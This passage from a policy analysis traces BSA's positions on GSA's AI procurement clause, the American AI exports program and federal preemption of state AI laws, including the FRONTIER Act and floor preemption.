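GSA presented the clause mainly as protection for government data. Its drafts also addressed the familiar risks that a software vendor might use a customer's data for advertising or store it in a format that makes changing suppliers difficult. Civil-society groups supported some of these aims but disagreed about the clause.

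CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy Project and EPIC (2026), four groups concerned with civil liberties, privacy and democracy, objected to the March draft as political pressure on AI companies. They argued that a system could become less safe if it were not allowed to refuse requests based on its vendor's policies, because those policies include protections against harmful outputs. They also thought that GSA's limits on human access to government data could prevent vendors from noticing a malfunction. They said GSA risked "the worst of both worlds", in which some vendors removed safeguards and responsible ones stopped selling to the government.

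The groups agreed with BSA that nobody can measure ideological neutrality, but they worried most that officials would use a vague rule to punish viewpoints they disliked. BSA's filing is about cost, liability and product design and does not make this argument. A separate civil-rights coalition viewed regulation through procurement more favorably. In *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026), it commended GSA for seeking comments and said it hoped to "strengthen and expand" the rules.

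Some large companies were blunter than BSA about the June draft. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw it. In *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, Will (2026) reported that Nvidia and Microsoft, a BSA member, also had serious objections, and that open source and the principles were among the main complaints.

### The clause in force

GSA issued the final text at the end of September 2026 as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its own procurement regulation for a category of contracts. Such deviations may add language required by an executive order or OMB memorandum, according to an earlier version of GSA's memo on them (GSA, 2026). The clause took effect on October 19. Contracting officers could use it immediately in new contracts and could choose to add it to existing ones, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy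 for new contracts*.

The largest change for BSA was in the principles. GSA dropped the ban on ideological judgments and most uses of the term "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make an LLM prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, which is close to the standard BSA proposed. Will also reported that GSA capped liability for decommissioning at 25% of the affected order, whereas BSA had wanted no liability.

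GSA also narrowed the supply-chain terms by removing the four roles and requiring contractors to pass on obligations only to subcontractors that handle government data. In the benefits example, the requirement would still cover the model firm if the agency's files reached that firm's servers. If the seller instead ran a downloaded model on its own servers, the model's developer would handle no government data and would seem to fall outside the requirement. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* lists other changes that resemble BSA's requests, including excluding technical system information and third parties' proprietary data from the government's outputs.

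BSA did not get the narrower scope it sought. The clause still covers companies that build on other firms' models, and it now expressly covers document and productivity tools in which an LLM is a material feature. In June, GSA had treated a word processor as an example of an exempt product. The government also kept its right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and may now suspend an LLM at any time. The foreign-control terms that contractors must pass on exempt models released in full, including their training data and code, but not those released only as weights.

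As with the Action Plan, it is hard to tell how much of this was due to BSA. GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer, and Nvidia had also argued that obligations should follow the data. GSA's new definition of information about government use closely resembles a test proposed by Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University.

Will (2026) reported in *'Hallelujah'* that Tillipman welcomed the retreat on the principles. Corynne McSherry of EFF was less comfortable, because "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". CDT's Quinn Anex-Ries thought that officials could still use the remaining language to pressure vendors, though with less room to do so than under the earlier drafts.

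As of early December 2026, the clause is in force, but GSA has not completed the formal rulemaking that would add it permanently to the agency's regulation. The rulemaking will include another public comment period, in which BSA can again ask GSA to exempt companies that do not develop the models they sell. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), published on November 27, recommends the clause's terms on testing replacement models as a template for commercial contracts.

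## AI exports and state AI laws: positions BSA took in other documents

Espinel mentioned neither exports nor state law in the July statement, but BSA took positions on both elsewhere. On exports, BSA wants the federal government to help sell American AI abroad and to keep export controls narrow.

### How the export program works

Under Executive Order 14320, each consortium of companies that applies to the Commerce Department must propose a full-stack package. The law firm Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program* lists the layers, including chips and servers, cloud and networking services, data pipelines, models and security systems. A package also needs applications for particular sectors, such as healthcare. The consortium must name the countries it wants to sell to and explain who will build, own and operate the data centers.

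After consulting other departments, the Secretary of Commerce chooses which packages to designate, and American officials then present these to foreign customers as standing offers. In its April 2026 call for proposals, the International Trade Administration, Commerce's export-promotion agency, said that a designated package may receive priority in government advocacy, export licensing and referrals for financing, but that designation does not guarantee financing, a license or a contract.

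The full-stack requirement is awkward for many of BSA's members. A company that sells tax or design software has no chips or data centers to offer, so it can take part only by finding partners that have them.

### What BSA asked for on exports

BSA asked for work on digital trade in March 2025, four months before Trump signed the order on AI exports. A digital trade agreement that lets data cross borders helps every company that sells in the market, whereas a package designated under the order mainly helps the companies in it.

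In its August 2025 blog post, BSA said that export promotion "could support" the goals it shared with the White House, but asked for "a more calibrated approach on export controls". It accepted narrowly tailored controls for specific national-security purposes, as long as they did not make American companies less competitive or slow the adoption of AI abroad. BSA did not name any control it wanted to change.

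Commerce launched the program on October 21, the last of the 90 days Trump had allowed. Kelley (2025), in *BSA SVP Global Policy Aaron Cooper Commends White House Engagement*, reported Cooper's view that the program should take a "flexible and modular approach" grounded in security and legal principles. "Modular" probably meant that companies could sell parts of the stack separately, which would suit an association of software companies.

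The International Trade Administration (2025) then asked for public comments to help design the call for proposals, and the Department of Commerce (2025) extended the deadline to December 13. BSA (2025) filed comments on December 11. It posted them with one sentence of thanks and no summary of its requests, unlike its March filing.

BSA (2026) welcomed the call for proposals in a statement on April 1. Craig Albright, who leads BSA's work with the US government, asked for "broad participation from technology leaders". Albright spoke of "full-stack solutions" and did not repeat the request for a modular program.

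The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reported 78 applications. Commerce designated the first 33 packages on November 16, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). By then the department had renamed the program American SI Exports, where SI stands for "super intelligence".

Salesforce, a BSA member, leads one of the 33 consortia. Its package includes its cloud architecture, its data-governance software, and AI agents that run on its own and other companies' models. So a software company can lead a full-stack bid, although Salesforce is much larger than most of BSA's members. The next phase may matter more for smaller members, because from November 30 companies could apply for support for single deals without offering the whole stack. This is close to what Cooper seemed to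 want in 2025, though there is no public evidence linking the change to BSA.

In *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (June 2026) warned that the AI exports program could become a way of approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. Salesforce illustrates the concern, since it says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. The program will have achieved something if designated companies win sales they would otherwise have lost, but it is too early to know whether they will.

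The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, restricts chip exports to overseas data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Data centers must check who owns or controls their customers. The Commerce Department also began requiring licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempted chips bound for American-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements.

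That exemption looks like the kind of calibration BSA requested. It should help members such as Microsoft and Oracle if they build data centers in those five countries, though the customer checks add to their costs. Commerce is accepting comments on the rule until mid-January 2027.

### The ten-year pause

BSA has consistently objected to the prospect of separate AI rules in each state, but it has been more cautious about the remedy. In March 2025 it complained to the White House that every federal agency and all 50 states might write their own AI rules. Congress was soon considering a drastic remedy that would require states to pause their AI laws for up to 10 years as a condition of receiving certain federal broadband money.

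In a June 26 statement on the proposed pause on state AI laws (BSA, 2025), Albright said the pause "seeks to address a worst-case scenario" in which states pass conflicting and unworkable laws that burden AI developers and users. Albright also said that BSA supports "clear and consistent national standards" that build public trust. BSA did not criticize the pause in the statement, but it did not ask Congress to pass it either.

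BSA probably chose not to endorse the pause, since an association that wanted it had good reason to say so while the Senate was deciding. Five days later, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the pause from the budget bill. BSA may have held back because a pause would have suspended state rules without replacing them with national ones. It argues that customers adopt AI when they trust it, and an absence of rules does little for trust. Its members may also have disagreed about the pause.

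Other trade groups were more direct about state AI laws. The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses of every kind, praised the Action Plan on July 23 for tackling conflicting state laws. TechNet, a network of technology executives, asked for a moratorium on state AI laws. BSA also complained about a patchwork of laws, but in August it asked for a federal AI law and a federal privacy law, which would place duties on companies as well as relieve them of conflicting state rules.

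The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), another technology trade group, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Nearly all of this would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. The number of enacted laws is a better measure of how many rules a company faces, but it includes laws that would not affect most software sellers.

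Without a national law, both associations have fought state bills one at a time. BSA campaigned in 2025 against California's Assembly Bill 1018. In May 2026, CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but the governor signed it.

### The December order and the case for state authority

On December 11, 2025, the day BSA filed its export comments, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on state AI laws. He directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband funds. He also asked for a legislative proposal for a national framework.

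BSA (2025) responded the same day, under a headline that welcomed the order's call for federal legislation. Albright praised the national approach and said the best way to remove barriers to AI was "legislation grounded in areas of consensus", but did not mention the lawsuits or the funding condition. As with the pause, BSA supported the stated aim but did not make clear what it thought of the method.

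Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes Alan Butler, president of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), one of the groups that objected to GSA's draft clause. Butler wrote that a president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". In July 2026, EPIC told the Federal Trade Commission that it has no power to preempt state law either. The commission was seeking comments on a proposed policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would give way wherever it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme.

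These objections are strong against preemption by the executive branch but not against preemption by Congress, where the argument is about policy. States have passed AI laws while Congress has not, and a national law might protect people less than the state laws it removed.

Federal pressure can affect state AI laws even without a court ruling, as Colorado shows. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the state's AI Act. Before any court decided the cases, Colorado replaced the act with a law based mainly on notices to consumers. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

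BSA gave a partial reply in *Preemption With Precision*, a blog post of January 21, 2026. In it, Albright accepted that states have "a historic and critical role" in protecting their people and said that Congress could learn from their laws. But he argued that a piecemeal approach does not serve AI developers, businesses that want to use AI, or consumers. This argument addresses the number of rules more than their strength. A consumer in a state with a strict law could still lose protection under a uniform national one.

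### Preempt With Precision

In the same post, Albright proposed a principle called "Preempt With Precision". Under this principle, when Congress sets a national approach to a specific AI issue, that approach would displace state laws on that issue but not on others.

BSA gives the safety of frontier models as an example. California's Senate Bill 53 requires safety assessments, public safety documents and incident reports, and New York's RAISE Act is similar. BSA suggests that Congress could require developers of frontier models that pose certain risks to write a safety framework and disclose relevant information about it. This would largely match what the two states already require, but it would displace their rules on the subject, so a developer could prepare one framework for the whole country without checking it against each state's definitions and deadlines.

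The federal law would not affect a state's laws against fraud, or its consumer and workplace protections. It would also leave in place a state AI law on a subject that Congress had not addressed, such as the use of AI to screen job applicants. Federal law would replace the state's rules on that use only if Congress later passed a law on AI in hiring. A moratorium, by contrast, suspends state AI rules on many subjects before Congress has agreed on a replacement for any of them.

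BSA argues that a bipartisan bill is easier to pass if legislators have to settle only one subject at a time. It chose frontier safety partly because the state laws address national-security dangers, such as the spread of weapons of mass destruction, which it says are often best handled federally.

The main difficulty is deciding whether state and federal rules address the same issue. Suppose a state requires independent audits of frontier models and the federal law doesn't mention audits. The state's rule would be preempted if the issue is frontier safety, but not if it is disclosure. BSA doesn't offer a test for such cases, and it doesn't require the federal rule to be as strict as the state rules it replaces.

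BSA also suggests that Congress could create a voluntary disclosure standard with a safe harbor, which would exempt companies that followed the standard from state transparency rules. Many companies would choose whichever was easier, the national standard or the states' requirements, so the safe harbor's value to the public would depend on how demanding Congress made the standard.

The example would place little burden on most BSA members, since few of them train frontier models. State rules on how businesses use AI are likely to affect more of them, and BSA's principle would leave those rules in place until Congress acts.

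### The White House framework and the bills in Congress

The White House called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in its legislative framework, published on March 20, 2026. The framework would leave some state laws in place. According to Baker Donelson's *Emerging Federal AI Policy*, these include generally applicable laws that protect children, such as bans on AI-generated sexual abuse material. EPIC called the framework "light on protection".

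Espinel welcomed the framework in BSA's *National AI Legislative Framework Sets Path for Action by Congress* (2026). She listed areas of consensus that included combating fraud, preparing workers and ensuring that developers can "fairly access training data", a subject the Action Plan had left out. She also repeated BSA's principle that a national law should allow "appropriate state-level flexibility". The reminder was useful because a minimally burdensome standard could still displace far more state law than BSA had proposed in January.

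On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act for feedback (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That wording seems broader than BSA's principle. For example, it might block a state law on the disclosure of training data, even if that law had nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

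BSA (2026) called the draft "credible and substantive" and said it wanted to comment on model definitions, thresholds, audits and reporting. Its statement did not mention preemption.

BSA (2026) gave its fullest account of what it wants from Congress in a July 10 letter to the leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee. It asked for duties that fit each company's role, a request it repeated two weeks later in its GSA filing. It said frontier safety rules should apply only to models that exceed a high threshold of computing power and that evaluations show to be a material risk to national security. It also said developers should report incidents to a single national body.

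BSA wrote that a national framework should cover "both AI development and use" and preempt "corresponding" state obligations. Preempting corresponding obligations is consistent with the January principle. Covering use goes well beyond the January example, because a federal law on the use of AI could reach hiring, lending, insurance and much else that states now regulate. If Congress wrote such a law, precise preemption could displace nearly as much state law as broad preemption. This would benefit BSA's members more than a law on frontier safety alone, but it would probably be much harder to pass.

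Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It covers only developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. States would keep their generally applicable laws, their rules for businesses and people that use AI, and their protections for minors. The bill's structure is close to that of BSA's January example.

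### After the November elections

Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that by mid-September there was almost no chance of a law before the elections. Democrats then won a majority in the House of Representatives. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", under which the federal law sets a minimum and more protective state laws remain in force.

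Suppose the federal law gives a developer 15 days to report a safety incident and one state allows only three. Under BSA's principle, the 15-day limit would apply everywhere. If the federal law set only a floor, the three-day limit would still apply in that state, and the developer might decide to meet it nationwide. The table compares the main proposals using two kinds of state law.

| Proposal | A strict state rule on frontier safety | A state law on AI in hiring, with no federal rule on the subject |
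|---|---|---|
| Ten-year pause, 2025 | Paused, if the state wants the broadband money | Paused, on the same condition |
| BSA's principle, January 2026 | Displaced once Congress legislates on frontier safety | Stands |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced, July 2026 | Barred if it puts new obligations on developers in the three areas | Stands |
| Floor preemption, November 2026 | Stands if more protective than the federal law | Stands |

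A floor would therefore give BSA a national standard without the uniformity it wants. If Congress set the floor high enough that few states wanted to exceed it, state laws might differ less, but frontier developers, including OpenAI, would face stricter duties everywhere. Courts might also have to decide which state laws are "more protective".

Trahan had not released the full text of the revised bill by late November. Unless Congress passes it before the session ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January 2027. The bill would also need Trump's signature.
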